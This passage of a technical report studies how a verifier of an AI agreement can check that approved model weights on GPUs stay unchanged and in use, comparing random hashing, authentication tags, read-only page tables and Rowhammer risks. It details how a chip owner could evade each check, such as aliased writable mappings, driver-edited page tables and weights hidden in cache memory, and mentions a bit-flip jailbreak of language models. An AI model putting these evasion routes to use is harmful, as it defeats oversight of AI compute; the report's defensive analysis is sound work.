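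The overhead may also be lower than the figures in the table. Generating text is mostly limited by memory bandwidth, and BLAKE3 leaves most of that bandwidth unused, so hashing and generation could partly overlap. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that supports this. A hash-based test ran on a 60 GB block of GPU memory at random times, about once a minute on average, while the chip was running language models. Over ten minutes, the test had a negligible effect on tokens per second and power draw.

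### Chips that wait for one another

Splitting the model over eight chips reduces the hashing time to 0.054 seconds per chip, because each has only 8.75 GB to hash. But if each layer is split across the chips, all eight have to finish their part of a layer before any can start the next, so when one chip pauses to hash its memory, the other seven have to wait.

If each of the eight chips hashes once a minute at its own time, the group loses eight pauses of 0.054 seconds, or 0.43 seconds a minute, as much as a single chip would lose by hashing the whole model. If all eight hash at the same time, the group loses only 0.054 seconds a minute. The difference grows with the size of the group. In a group of 64 chips with 70 GB of weights each, at least one chip would be paused 37% of the time if the chips hashed separately, compared with 0.7% if they all hashed together.

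Pausing together can make cheating harder to detect, however. The calculation for random checks in the previous section assumed that each chip is checked at its own random times. Eight chips checked at the same times count as one, so the chance of catching ten hours of fine-tuning on all eight, at 0.1 checks a day, falls from 28% to 4%. The verifier can get back to 28% by checking the group eight times as often, but this also brings the total pause back to where it was. Shared pauses therefore gain nothing against an owner who cheats on all eight chips, but they do help against one who cheats on a single chip, since that chip gets eight times as many checks for the same loss of service.

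Write-locking the memory lets the chip keep working during the hash instead of freezing. Hashing still slows the chip somewhat, and in a group of chips that run in lockstep, the slowest one delays the rest.

### Checking only some of the blocks

A verifier does not have to hash everything to find a large change. If a fraction $q$ of the blocks has changed and the check picks $k$ blocks at random, the probability of hitting at least one changed block is

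$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

If 1% of the blocks have changed, hashing 459 blocks chosen at random gives a 99% chance of detecting a change. With 4 KB blocks, that means hashing less than 2 MB instead of 70 GB. But if only one of the 17 million blocks has changed, a sample of that size has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of including it.

Whether this matters depends on how widely training changes the stored weights. An update can be too small to change a stored weight at all. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a change of less than about 0.2% is lost in rounding. In a one-byte format with three fraction bits, even a 3% change can be lost. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, usually makes small updates, and so does gentle fine-tuning. Either could leave many stored weights unchanged.

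This helps the owner surprisingly little, because one changed weight is enough to change the hash of its whole block. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the weights has changed, scattered at random, and each block holds 4,096 one-byte weights. The fraction of changed blocks is

$$q = 1-(1-r)^{4096}$$

If one weight in a thousand has changed, 98% of the blocks contain a changed weight, and a handful of samples would include such a block. If only one weight in 100,000 has changed, 4% of the blocks contain one, and 459 samples are practically certain to include at least one of those blocks.

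Changes can also be concentrated. Gan and Ghodsi mention fine-tuning that modifies some layers and freezes the rest. If an owner retrains one of 80 equally large layers, about 1.25% of the blocks change, and sampling 367 blocks gives a 99% chance of detecting the change. A change confined to a single block is more typical of a memory fault or deliberate sabotage than of training.

The exception is training that leaves the base weights unchanged. Duddu and He, for example, make their models more resistant to leaking secrets by training only small adapters. As long as the adapter stays in separate memory, no block of the base model changes, so neither hashing a sample of blocks nor hashing all of them would detect the training. If the owner merges the adapter into the base weights, the changes spread over every matrix the adapter affects, and sampling works again.

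Sampling also makes it practical to check without pause. Suppose a chip spends 1% of the A100's hashing capacity on 4 KB blocks picked in a secret random order, and that hashing scattered blocks is as fast as hashing them in sequence. It would check about 400,000 blocks a second, or 459 in a little over a millisecond. Producing one token requires reading the whole model, which takes about 20 milliseconds, so an owner who replaced 1% of the weights would almost certainly be caught before the chip had produced a token with them. Replacing more of the weights would make detection faster. If every pass checks each block once and the next pass uses a new order, even a single changed block would go undetected for at most about 90 seconds.

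### Who runs the hash

All these figures, and most of the software described so far, assume that whoever computes the hash is honest. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check wants a true answer and that any tampering happened before the weights reached the GPU. Their signing procedure copies the private signing key into GPU memory. That is reasonable for a publisher signing its own model, but an owner who wanted to deceive a verifier could take the key from there and sign any hash.

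Spoczynski and Melara trust the GPU itself. They rely on a future Intel feature, which would extend the CPU's hardware protection to the accelerator, to prove that the hashing code ran unaltered. Duddu and He already run their hash inside a protected environment, which signs the result and ties it to each answer the model gives. They hash the weights only once, at start-up, and rely on the hardware's isolation to keep them unchanged. They leave side-channel attacks out of scope, and their users have to trust Intel and Nvidia. Monfared and colleagues consider this kind of protection too weak against a well-resourced owner, because researchers have already broken it at low cost and Nvidia does not claim that it withstands advanced physical attacks.

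Shavit proposed having the chip's firmware hash the weights. The network card could instead hash them as they arrive, which would take the work off the GPU. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that does this for model data. Such a design would check the weights only as they arrive, not while they are in memory.

Even a hashing program that hasn't been tampered with can read the wrong memory. The program refers to the weights by address, and the driver, which is software on the owner's server, decides which physical memory each address points to. Nvidia's software lets GPU programs read the server's host memory directly, so an owner could point the program at a clean copy of the weights there and fill the HBM with something else. The program would return the correct hash, but it would take longer because the data would have to cross the PCIe link.

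### Using time as evidence

Software-based attestation uses delays like this in place of a secret key. The verifier sends a random number, and the device has to compute a checksum from that number and the contents of its memory. The checksum program uses the hardware so fully that any additional instruction slows it down measurably. The verifier accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives in time.

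The method is older than AI accelerators. SAGE, a system that Ivanov and colleagues presented in 2023, applied it to Nvidia's A100 to try to make code running on a GPU trustworthy without special security hardware. The weakness of all such schemes is that the verifier has to know the fastest possible time for computing the checksum. An owner who can compute it faster than expected, for instance on a newer chip, can use the time left over to cheat.

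Monfared and colleagues use timing for a narrower purpose, which is to find out whether data is really in the GPU's own memory. They assume that neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. Their test on an H100 works as follows:

1. The verifier has 60 GB of the GPU's memory filled with random data, which the owner cannot compress.
2. After a random wait of up to 120 seconds, it sends fresh random numbers.
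3. The GPU computes a keyed hash using this data. The hash function, Argon2id, jumps around in memory in a way that depends on its earlier results, so the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.
4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took, and then picks a new random wait.

In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than in HBM, so the two groups were easy to tell apart. The researchers also ran language models alongside the test. One with 72 billion weights did not fit in HBM beside the 60 GB block, so part of the block spilled into host memory and the answers became visibly slower. An owner can avoid this by keeping the block in HBM, but then the large model runs much more slowly.

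Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they have not set formal thresholds for a suspicious delay or measured how often the test raises false alarms or misses cheating, and they do not claim the result is cryptographic proof. They add a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences between types of GPU, but it identifies only the type, not the individual chip. Their threat model allows the owner to pass the challenge to another GPU of the same type. This is a serious gap for a verifier of an AI agreement, because a spare H100 could answer for one that was busy training. Challenging all declared chips at once would keep them from answering for each other, but an undeclared chip could still answer for one of them.

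By the paper's estimate, the delay should be about the size of the data divided by the speed of the link. Moving 60 GB over a 64 GB/s link takes at least 0.94 seconds, but a delay of 350 milliseconds corresponds to only about 22 GB. If the test touches only part of the block, the owner may be able to use the rest for something else. Small evictions are also hard to detect, since moving one gigabyte to host memory adds only about 16 milliseconds, which an unsteady network could hide. Moving the data to a neighbouring GPU would be even harder to detect, because NVLink is much faster than PCIe.

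For the same reason, timing tests do not work well with small samples. An owner could fetch 459 blocks of 4 KB from host memory in about 30 microseconds, a delay far too short for a remote verifier to notice. A timing test therefore has to read many gigabytes, far more than sampling does.

The test also doesn't check the weights directly. The random block only fills memory, and it leaves just 20 GB of an 80 GB chip for real work. A verifier could avoid wasting that memory by using the approved weights as the block, but it would need to know the right answers without seeing the weights. A machine that both sides trust could prepare challenges and answers when the approved model is registered, and the verifier would use each only once. One challenge a minute for a year would require about 526,000 answers, or 17 MB at 32 bytes each.

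### Choosing between the three

The table compares the three ways of rehashing 70 GB at the speed that Xia and colleagues measured, assuming that the hasher is honest and reads the right memory.

| Rehashing | Cost | Remaining gap | What else the verifier must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule, once a minute | 0.7% of chip time | Nearly the whole minute, every minute | Nothing |
| At random, once a minute on average | 0.7% of chip time | A change lasting one minute escapes with a chance of 37%, and one lasting five minutes with 0.7% | The owner cannot predict the moments |
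| Without pause, in random order | 1% of hashing capacity | About a millisecond if 1% of the blocks change, and up to 90 seconds for a single block | The owner cannot predict the order |

Random full passes use no more resources than scheduled ones, so a schedule makes sense only for catching faults and loading errors, which are not timed to evade it. Checking random blocks continuously uses about as much and leaves by far the least time for a change large enough to come from training to go undetected. It is also the most demanding option, because the hasher has to run alongside the owner's workload at all times, keep its choice of blocks secret and know which physical memory it is reading. Software under the owner's control cannot guarantee any of this.

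## Authenticating weights every time they are read

Even continuous random checks leave a short gap in which changed weights can go unnoticed. A circuit on the accelerator could close this gap by checking every block of weights as it arrives from memory, so that altered weights fail the check before the arithmetic units use them. Chip designers have worked on such circuits for years, but their aim has been to protect an honest user's model from attackers.

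### Tags made with a secret key

Storing a plain hash next to each block would not help, because anyone who changed the block could replace the hash too. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that depends on a secret key as well as on the data. Only someone with the key can make a valid one, so the tags can sit in the same unprotected memory as the weights. *SeDA* (2025), a design for secure AI accelerators, uses a common form:

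$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{data},\ \text{address},\ \text{version})$$

Here $k$ is the key, the address is the block's place in memory, and the version number goes up each time the chip writes there. The circuit works in three steps:

1. When the chip writes a block to memory, the circuit computes the tag $t$ and stores it too.
2. When the chip reads the block back, the circuit fetches the tag and computes it again from the data that arrived.
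3. If the two tags match, the chip may use the block. If they differ, the circuit raises an alarm or discards the results.

With an 8-byte tag, a forger who lacks the key has a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of guessing correctly.

### Small blocks or large ones

Tags take up memory, and the chip has to fetch them along with the weights. The cost depends on how much data each tag covers. For 8-byte tags and the 70 GB model, it would be:

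| Data covered by one tag | Tags for the whole model | Extra memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 8.75 GB | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 1.1 GB | 1.6% |
| 4 KB | 137 MB | 0.2% |
| One of 80 layers (875 MB) | 640 bytes | almost none |

Since memory bandwidth limits text generation, tags on every 64 bytes would slow a single conversation from about 50 tokens a second to 44.

A chip can't check a block's tag until the whole block has arrived, so a chip that checks before computing has to hold the block somewhere in the meantime. That is easy for a 4 KB block but impossible for an 875 MB layer when the caches hold only tens of megabytes. With one tag per layer, the chip therefore has to compute with weights it has not finished checking. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) even allows a single tag for the whole model,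 so the check finishes only when the model has finished running. This delay hardly matters to a verifier, who mainly wants to find out about altered weights, as long as the owner cannot erase the record of a failed check.

Xuan and colleagues simulated several designs on a chip resembling Google's first TPU. Tagging every 64 bytes slowed the chip by 10.9%, and tagging every 512 bytes slowed it by 4.3%. Their own design, which tags each layer, had almost no effect on speed. The simulated memory delivered 20 GB/s, less than 1% of an H100's memory bandwidth.

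Large blocks may also fit badly with the order a chip reads data in. *Seculator* (2022) calls 512-byte blocks impractical for modern image networks, because each layer would have to read its input in the order the previous layer wrote it. This matters less for weights, which the chip reads in much the same order for every token.

### Putting an old block back

A valid tag shows that the key holder once wrote this data at this address, but not that it is the latest data written there. In a replay attack, an attacker copies a block and its tag, waits until the chip has replaced them, and then puts the old pair back.

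The version number prevents an attacker from replaying an old block with its old tag, because the tag no longer matches once the number has gone up. But the chip has to know the current version of every block. *MgX* (Hua, Umar et al., 2020) describes how secure processors usually do this. A 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes adds 11% to the data, which is too much to keep on the chip. If the numbers are stored in ordinary memory, an attacker can replay them along with the block and its tag. The processor therefore builds a hash tree, such as a Merkle tree, over the version numbers and keeps only the root on the chip, which adds memory traffic for both reads and writes. In the paper's simulation of an AI accelerator, this arrangement increased memory traffic during inference by 29% and running time by 15%.

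### Why unchanging weights cost less

While a chip only serves a model, each block of weights has one version, so one version number can cover all the blocks. MgX keeps this number in a register on the chip and increases it whenever a new model is loaded, so the weights need no version numbers in memory and no hash tree. MgX uses one authentication tag per kilobyte because accelerators read weights in long runs. It increased memory traffic during inference by 0.8% on average and running time by less than 1%.

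These results also come from simulation, here of an open-source accelerator running small image classifiers. *GuardNN* (2020), a related design, reached the prototype stage on a reprogrammable chip, but the prototype encrypted memory without checking its integrity.

Yuan, Awad and colleagues, in *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs*, apply the idea to GPUs, whose programs mix data that changes with data that does not. Their hardware treats a region as read-only once a program has copied its input there. Such regions need only MACs and one shared counter on the chip. After the first write to such a region, the hardware stops treating it as read-only, gives its blocks their own version numbers and adds them to the hash tree. Where a program reads memory in long runs, one 8-byte MAC covers 4 KB.

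In simulations with fifteen memory-intensive programs, conventional protection slowed the GPU by 53.9% on average and the new design slowed it by 8.1%. The special treatment of read-only data accounts for only about 2.5 percentage points of this improvement. One program read memory much as text generation does, with over 99% of its accesses going to unchanging data and over 99% in long runs. For that program, the protection used only 0.78% more bandwidth.

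Read-only data is not entirely safe from replay. If a program loads new input into a region, an attacker can put back the input that was there before, so the shared counter has to change between loads. For weights, a tag should therefore depend on at least three things besides the data:

- **Position.** Xuan and colleagues show what can go wrong when a chip merges the tags of a layer with XOR, an operation that gives the same result in any order. An attacker can swap two blocks without changing the merged tag, unless each block's own tag includes its position.
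- **Model.** Without this, an attacker could assemble a patchwork from the blocks of two approved models.
- **Loading session.** Without this, an attacker could bring back a model that the chip held earlier, such as one that has since lost its approval.

### SILK's checks inside the weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for language models whose weights take up only a few bits each, which avoids most tag traffic by hiding checks in the weights themselves. Rounding a weight to 4 bits already loses precision, so changing its lowest bit often does little further harm. SILK divides 4-bit weights into units of 256 bytes and flips some of the lowest bits in each unit so that they encode a secret 36-bit check. Each check also depends on earlier units, so the checks also verify the units' order. Each group of 32 units (8 KB) also has an ordinary 16-byte tag, which adds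 only 0.2% to the data.

A computation can normally use a unit once the unit's own check and the next unit's check have passed. A forgery has about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting this far. Results can leave the chip only after the 16-byte tag has also passed its check, which lowers the chance of an undetected forgery to about 1 in $2^{122}$.

The hidden checks make a model slightly worse. Qi and colleagues tested TinyLlama and several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average with 4-bit weights.

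In a simulation of the circuit reading all the weights of the smallest Qwen model, SILK added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design with a tag on every 256 bytes and 1.19% for one with a tag on every 512 bytes. A chip that computed first and checked only the 8 KB tags afterwards added 0.25%. This guarantee is weaker, but it might be enough for a verifier who only needs to detect changes.

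The design works best when the chip reads weights in order. Fetching a single 512-byte piece from a random location required moving 8.7 times as much data, but this would seldom matter when the chip reads whole layers or experts.

Qi and colleagues simulated the SILK circuit in detail and worked out which logic gates it would need in a 7-nanometre process, but nobody has built it as a chip. In the test with the 0.41% overhead, it handled 4 bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 GB/s at its planned clock speed. An H100 reads its memory about 1,400 times as fast. The 1,400 copies needed to match that speed would take up roughly 68 square millimetres, or 8% of the H100's main die. A circuit designed for HBM from the start might need less area.

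### Who holds the key

These designs protect a user who wants the right weights to run. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), for example, considers a customer who rents a cloud GPU. The attacker controls all the server's software and has physical access to the machine, but the customer holds the key to the protected work. In an AI agreement, the user with the key would be the suspect. A user who had the tagging key could train any model, tag the new weights and pass every check.

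Keeping the key inside the chip does not stop the owner from getting valid tags for new weights. In the design by Yuan and colleagues, the GPU generates its own keys when a program starts, but it also makes valid tags for whatever the program writes. MgX supports training, so after each update it raises the model's version number and tags the new weights.

A verifier needs a chip that makes tags for weights only during an approved load. None of these designs does that, but a new one could combine their parts:

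1. The chip receives a list of hashes of approved shards, signed by the parties to the agreement.
2. When the owner starts loading a model, the chip generates a fresh key and raises a counter that the owner cannot reset.
3. As the weights arrive, the chip tags each block and also computes a hash of the whole shard.
4. If the hash is on the list, the chip starts using the weights. If not, it deletes the key, which makes the tags worthless.
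5. The chip uses a different key for everything else, such as the key-value cache, so that other data cannot pass as weights.

The verifier would never see the weights. The chip could accept changes to the list only if enough of the previously agreed parties approve them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes this rule for updates to its guarantee processor, an auditable chip that checks how an accelerator is used.

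SILK would be harder to adapt. A trusted program has to hide the checks in the weights before loading, and it needs both the key and the weights. The owner must not have the key and the verifier must not see the weights, so neither could run the program alone. The resulting weights also depend on the key, so the verifier would need a separate list of hashes for each key.

The counters should stay on the accelerator as well. According to *Seculator*, GuardNN leaves version numbers to software on the server's CPU, and another design, TNPU, keeps them in the CPU's protected memory. Either choice would require the verifier to trust a second chip.

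Whether HBM needs MACs is less clear. Volos and colleagues decided against them because HBM sits inside the GPU's package, where they considered tampering extremely difficult, and because a hash tree would take up scarce memory and bandwidth. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's current confidential computing likewise leaves weights in HBM as plaintext behind access controls. If the owner can change HBM only through the chip's memory controller, blocking writes there would protect the weights with less overhead than MACs.

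MACs would be more useful against a state that can open the package, or for experts that are kept in host memory until they are used. A state that can open the package might also extract the key, but using a different key for each chip and each load would limit the damage. MACs may also use significant power. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting and authenticating all HBM traffic would take about 11% of an H100's power, though they also suggest checking only a random part of the traffic if the hardware cannot keep up.

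### When the owner also writes the code

Even all of this would not prove the use claim, because the chip could still compute with other weights. Its arithmetic units process a weight matrix like any other array of numbers. The owner's program could put undeclared weights in memory meant for the key-value cache and compute with them. The chip tags anything the program writes there, so every check would pass. If eight H100s share the 70 GB model, each has about 71 GB left over, enough for a second model of the same size.

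The program could also change approved weights after they pass the check. It would read a block, add a small correction from ordinary memory, and compute with the sum. The chip would then run a different model even though nothing in the weight region had changed.

A stricter chip could require one input to every matrix multiplication to be approved weights. This would break ordinary inference, because a language model also multiplies newly computed values by the contents of its key-value cache, and neither is a weight. The chip would have to allow these multiplications, and it could not easily tell them apart from multiplications by hidden weights. Limiting the size of the cache would make it harder to hide a large model, but it would do little against a small adapter and would reduce how many conversations an honest owner could serve at once.

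SILK avoids the problem by assuming that descriptions of what each memory region holds can be trusted, and Qi and colleagues do not try to defend against a malicious model that someone has authorised. A verifier who cannot make such assumptions would also have to control the code, for instance through Shavit's option of letting the chip run only approved programs. Whoever approved a program would have to confirm that it took its weights only from the protected region and did not alter them before using them. They would have to repeat this for every update to the serving software, which the owner may want to keep as secret as the weights.

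## Read-only page permissions on a GPU

A GPU's memory management unit (MMU) translates the addresses that programs use and blocks writes to memory marked read-only. Because the GPU does this anyway, making the weights read-only adds almost no overhead, whereas hashing takes chip time and message authentication codes (MACs) take memory and bandwidth. A verifier can't simply trust this protection, though, because the owner's software decides which memory is read-only.

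### From a program's address to a physical one

A GPU program uses virtual addresses, which the MMU translates into physical addresses by looking them up in a page table. The page table divides memory into blocks called pages. Each running program has its own page table, stored in the GPU's memory (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024, *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*).

Nvidia's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* sets out the format for the company's 2016 generation of GPUs, which used 49-bit addresses. The table is a tree with up to five levels. For a 2 MB page, the largest size, the lookup works as follows:

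1. The MMU checks a small cache of recent translations. If it finds the page there, it goes straight to step 5.
2. Otherwise, the first 2 bits of the address pick one of four entries at the top of the tree. That entry gives the location of a table on the next level.
3. The next 9 bits pick one of 512 entries in that table, and another 9 bits pick one of 512 entries on the level below.
4. The next 8 bits pick one of 256 entries. This entry holds the physical address of the page and its permissions, including a read-only bit.
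5. The remaining 21 bits give the position within the page. If the program wants to write and the read-only bit is 1, the MMU refuses.

Smaller pages, of 64 KB or 4 KB, need one more page-table level. The H100 uses 57-bit addresses and adds another level, but its entries still contain a read-only bit.

An 8.75 GB shard fills about 4,200 pages of 2 MB. At 16 bytes each, the page-table entries that control whether a program may write to the shard take up only 67 KB.

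A refused write leaves the memory unchanged and causes a fault. The GPU reports the fault to the driver, which normally stops the program. The verifier learns of the attempt only if the driver passes on the report.

### Who fills in the table

Volos and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the driver creates the page tables in GPU memory and updates them over the PCIe link. In recent Nvidia chips, a controller called the GPU System Processor runs signed firmware and has taken over part of the driver's work, but code on the server's CPU can still fill in page tables. *Add MMU v2 page table types*, a patch for an open-source Linux driver called Nova, defines the entries for several Nvidia generations and labels the read-only bit "Write protection". Nvidia has also published the source code of its kernel driver, so an owner can modify it.

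Ordinary programs request page permissions from the driver. Nvidia's *Virtual Memory Management* describes how this works in CUDA, the company's programming platform. The program allocates physical memory, reserves a range of virtual addresses, maps the memory to those addresses, and then sets the access rights. It crashes if it uses the addresses before setting those rights.

Nvidia's sample code grants read and write access. *oxicuda-memory 0.1.5*, a third-party library built on these functions, also lists read-only and no-access settings. AMD's *Virtual memory management* describes the same four steps for AMD's GPUs. Microsoft's *DXGK_PTE structure* includes a read-only flag in the generic page-table entry that Windows uses for GPUs.

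An inference server could therefore load the weights with write access and then make their pages read-only. However, the program can call the same function again to restore write access. Nvidia's reference manual also lists a function that returns the current setting. A verifier could ask for that function's result, but it would come from the owner's driver.

### The argument for trusting read-only pages

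For read-only pages to keep the weights fixed, four things have to be true:

- Every page-table entry that leads to the weights is read-only.
- Every write to memory goes through one of these entries.
- Nobody changes the entries.
- Memory changes only when something writes to it.

An honest company can set up most of this on its own servers, but an owner who wants to deceive a verifier can get around it in several ways.

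### A second address for the same page

The read-only bit belongs to a page-table entry, not to the physical memory. If two entries point to the same physical page, one can be read-only and the other writable. The program that generates text could use the read-only addresses while a training program changes the weights through the writable ones.

CUDA openly supports mapping one allocation at several addresses, which Nvidia calls virtual aliasing. The only complication is that a change made through one address may not be visible through another until the operation that made it has finished. This is a minor limitation for an owner, who can finish a training step before using the new weights. Windows allows the same thing, according to Microsoft's *GpuMmu model*.

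The second address can also belong to another program or another GPU. A program can export a handle that identifies an allocation, and another program can import the handle and map the memory. Access rights apply to each device separately, so a neighbouring GPU can have write access to memory that is read-only for the GPU that holds it. GPUs in different servers can also map one another's memory over some NVLink networks.

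These features have legitimate uses. A server that moves experts in and out of HBM might load them through a writable address and compute with them through a read-only one, so a verifier could not treat every writable mapping as evidence of cheating.

Finding all the mappings is also laborious. A page table maps virtual addresses to physical ones, so it doesn't list all the virtual addresses that map to a given physical page. The verifier would have to search the tables of every program on the chip and on every other GPU that might have access. A small trusted table sorted by physical page would be easier to check, but it would work only if the driver couldn't bypass it.

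### Writes by other routes

Besides the arithmetic cores, a GPU's copy engines can write to its memory. They move data in and out of the GPU while the cores do other work. Volos and colleagues describe them as translating virtual addresses too, so page permissions apply to them, but the permissions depend on which program's page table they use. A copy engine working for a program with a writable mapping can overwrite weights that are read-only for other programs.

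The server's CPU can also reach GPU memory directly over PCIe, which is how the driver updates page tables. Guo and colleagues copied out the contents of a GPU's memory and reconstructed the page tables from them. They used direct memory access, in which a device transfers data without going through an ordinary program. They only needed to read the memory, but a driver can also use such routes to write to it.

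Network cards can also write to GPU memory, which lets servers exchange data without copying it to host memory first. The driver sets which part of GPU memory the card can reach. Making the weights read-only for the inference program doesn't guarantee that the card can't write to them, so a verifier relying on read-only pages would also need to know that the driver excluded the weights from that part or that the GPU applies the same restrictions to incoming network writes.

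### Changing the table itself

An owner who controls the driver can also clear the read-only bits. Clearing or restoring them means rewriting the shard's 67 KB of page-table entries, which takes about a microsecond at the peak speed of PCIe 5.0, plus the time the GPU needs to discard its cached translations. Restoring the shard itself over PCIe takes about 0.14 seconds. Periodic checks of the page table would therefore be even easier to evade than periodic hashes of the weights.

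The owner could also make the weights writable without editing the entries. The driver tells the GPU where each program's page table begins, so it could keep two complete tables, only one of which makes the weights read-only, and switch between them.

In Nvidia's page-table format, an entry can point to the GPU's own memory, another GPU's memory or host memory. The driver could therefore leave the approved weights untouched in read-only pages and map the inference program's addresses to a different model. This would satisfy the continuity claim but not the use claim.

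### Graviton's attempt to take the table away from the driver

Volos and colleagues worried that a hostile driver could map a cloud customer's memory into another program and read or change it. They concluded that such attacks were hard to prevent without hardware support.

In Graviton, a 2018 design, the driver cannot write directly to the page tables of protected programs. It has to send its requests to the command processor, a unit on the GPU that receives work from the server. The command processor tracks which program owns which memory and rejects mappings that would give anyone else access. It also clears memory when a protected program ends, so the next program cannot read what it left.

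The design changes the command processor and the PCIe controller but leaves the cores, MMU and memory controller as they are. No GPU had these features, so Volos and colleagues emulated them on Nvidia Titan cards, using the server's CPU in place of the missing hardware. Machine-learning programs ran 17% to 33% slower. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting and authenticating data and commands on their way to the GPU, so controlling the page tables alone might slow programs much less.

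Like the MAC designs, Graviton protects the party that a verifier suspects, and that party can still change its own weights. To prevent this, the command processor would have to reject that party's requests too, which would require a lock that neither the driver nor the program could release.

### Protection against bugs and outsiders

Read-only pages are more useful to an honest owner. Guo and colleagues studied buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated to a piece of data. They worked mainly with an Nvidia RTX 3080, a consumer card, and found that GPUs lacked protections that CPUs have long had. Programs could overwrite their own code, and the GPU would run data as code.

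An attacker could use such a bug to take over a GPU program and change a model's weights. In the worst cases, the model became no more accurate than random guessing. Guo and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia in October 2023.

If the weights had been in read-only pages with no writable alias, an attacker confined to that program could not have overwritten them. The same protection stops accidental writes by faulty software. It removes one easy way to damage a model, but an attacker who had taken over the program could still change its code to compute with other numbers.

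The protection works only if the attacker has fewer privileges than the driver. That is a reasonable assumption about a customer who sends malicious input to a server, but not about the server's owner. Read-only pages therefore give a verifier little assurance, though they add so little overhead that an honest operator has good reason to use them.

### Bits that flip without a write

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing some rows of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows enough to flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. These flips happen without a write to the affected row, so the MMU can't block them and a write log doesn't record them.

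*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete GPU, more than a decade after it became known on CPUs. The attack flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card. In tests on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, a single flip in the wrong place cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%.

In 2026, *GPUBreach* showed that an unprivileged GPU program could use the same effect to alter page tables and gain access to other programs' memory. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys and changed a model's machine code, which degraded the model more stealthily than earlier attacks had. They also gained full control of the server despite the IOMMU, which is supposed to limit which host memory the GPU can reach. Two other attacks that year, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took control of servers, but only with the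 IOMMU turned off.

A later attack produced far more flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, give these figures for the A6000 with error correction turned off:

| Attack | Bit flips per GB |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

An owner who controls the driver can make weights writable without Rowhammer. The attacks matter more for designs that take control of the page tables away from the driver but leave the tables in ordinary GPU memory. Altering one entry could restore write access, and the owner could change the weights with ordinary writes. Such a design would have to protect the page tables against bit flips as well as against the driver, for instance by authenticating them when the MMU reads them.

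### Why a few flips can ruin a model but not train one

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format used in the GPUHammer experiments, an ordinary nonzero weight has the value

$$w = (-1)^s \cdot 2^{\,e-15}\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

where $s$ gives the sign, $e$ is a 5-bit exponent and $m$ is a 10-bit fraction. If the highest bit of $e$ changes from 0 to 1, the exponent rises by 16 and the weight becomes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as large. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. It can then swamp the other numbers in its layer, and later layers carry the error forward.

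Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar also tested two flips in the fraction, and neither changed any model's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

Training needs calculated changes to large numbers of weights, but Rowhammer can flip only certain vulnerable cells, whose locations vary from chip to chip. A vulnerable cell typically flips in only one direction, and undoing the flip requires an ordinary write.

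Even the RTX A5000, the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, had about 378,000 bit flips per GB, or roughly one in every 21,000 bits. If each weight took one byte, fewer than one weight in 2,600 would have a bit that could flip, and it would often be the wrong bit. These flips give far too little control to carry out the 70 GB update that a single full training step requires.

A few carefully chosen bit flips can still do more than break a model. *GPUThor* cites a study that jailbroke language models, getting them past their restrictions, with at most 25 targeted flips. But an attacker must first compute which bits to change, and the attack works only if the memory cells holding those bits happen to be vulnerable.

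Rehashing all the weights would detect any bit flip that was still present, and a MAC would normally detect it at the next read. Hashing a small random sample would probably miss it.

### Which memory is vulnerable

All the successful attacks described here were on cards with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory common in workstations, and not on accelerators with HBM. The two papers by Lin and colleagues report these results:

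| GPUs | Memory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6, error correction off | About 73,000 to 378,000 flips per GB |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6, error correction on | About one uncorrectable error an hour, and a successful takeover of the server with the IOMMU off |
| RTX 3080 laptop version, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and newer workstation cards | GDDR6 or GDDR6X | No flips |
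| A30 and A100 | HBM2 and HBM2e | No flips |

On the A6000, error correction appears to protect each 16-byte piece of data separately. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but with three it may change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. Nvidia recommends turning error correction on as a defence against Rowhammer. This stopped the earlier attacks, but GPUThor produced enough flips to get past it.

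Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that error correction slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and the correction bits took up about 6.5% of its memory. Systems with such cards therefore often leave it off by default. GPUThor found four cards vulnerable, and the cloud provider used for three of them did not let customers turn error correction on. A verifier who wanted to rely on error correction would need evidence that the owner had kept it on.

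Error correction provides a partial record of bit flips. The GPU counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise could reveal an attack. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. The most serious errors are flips that fool the correction code, and these do not trigger the mechanism that takes faulty rows out of use, so monitoring that mechanism alone would miss them.

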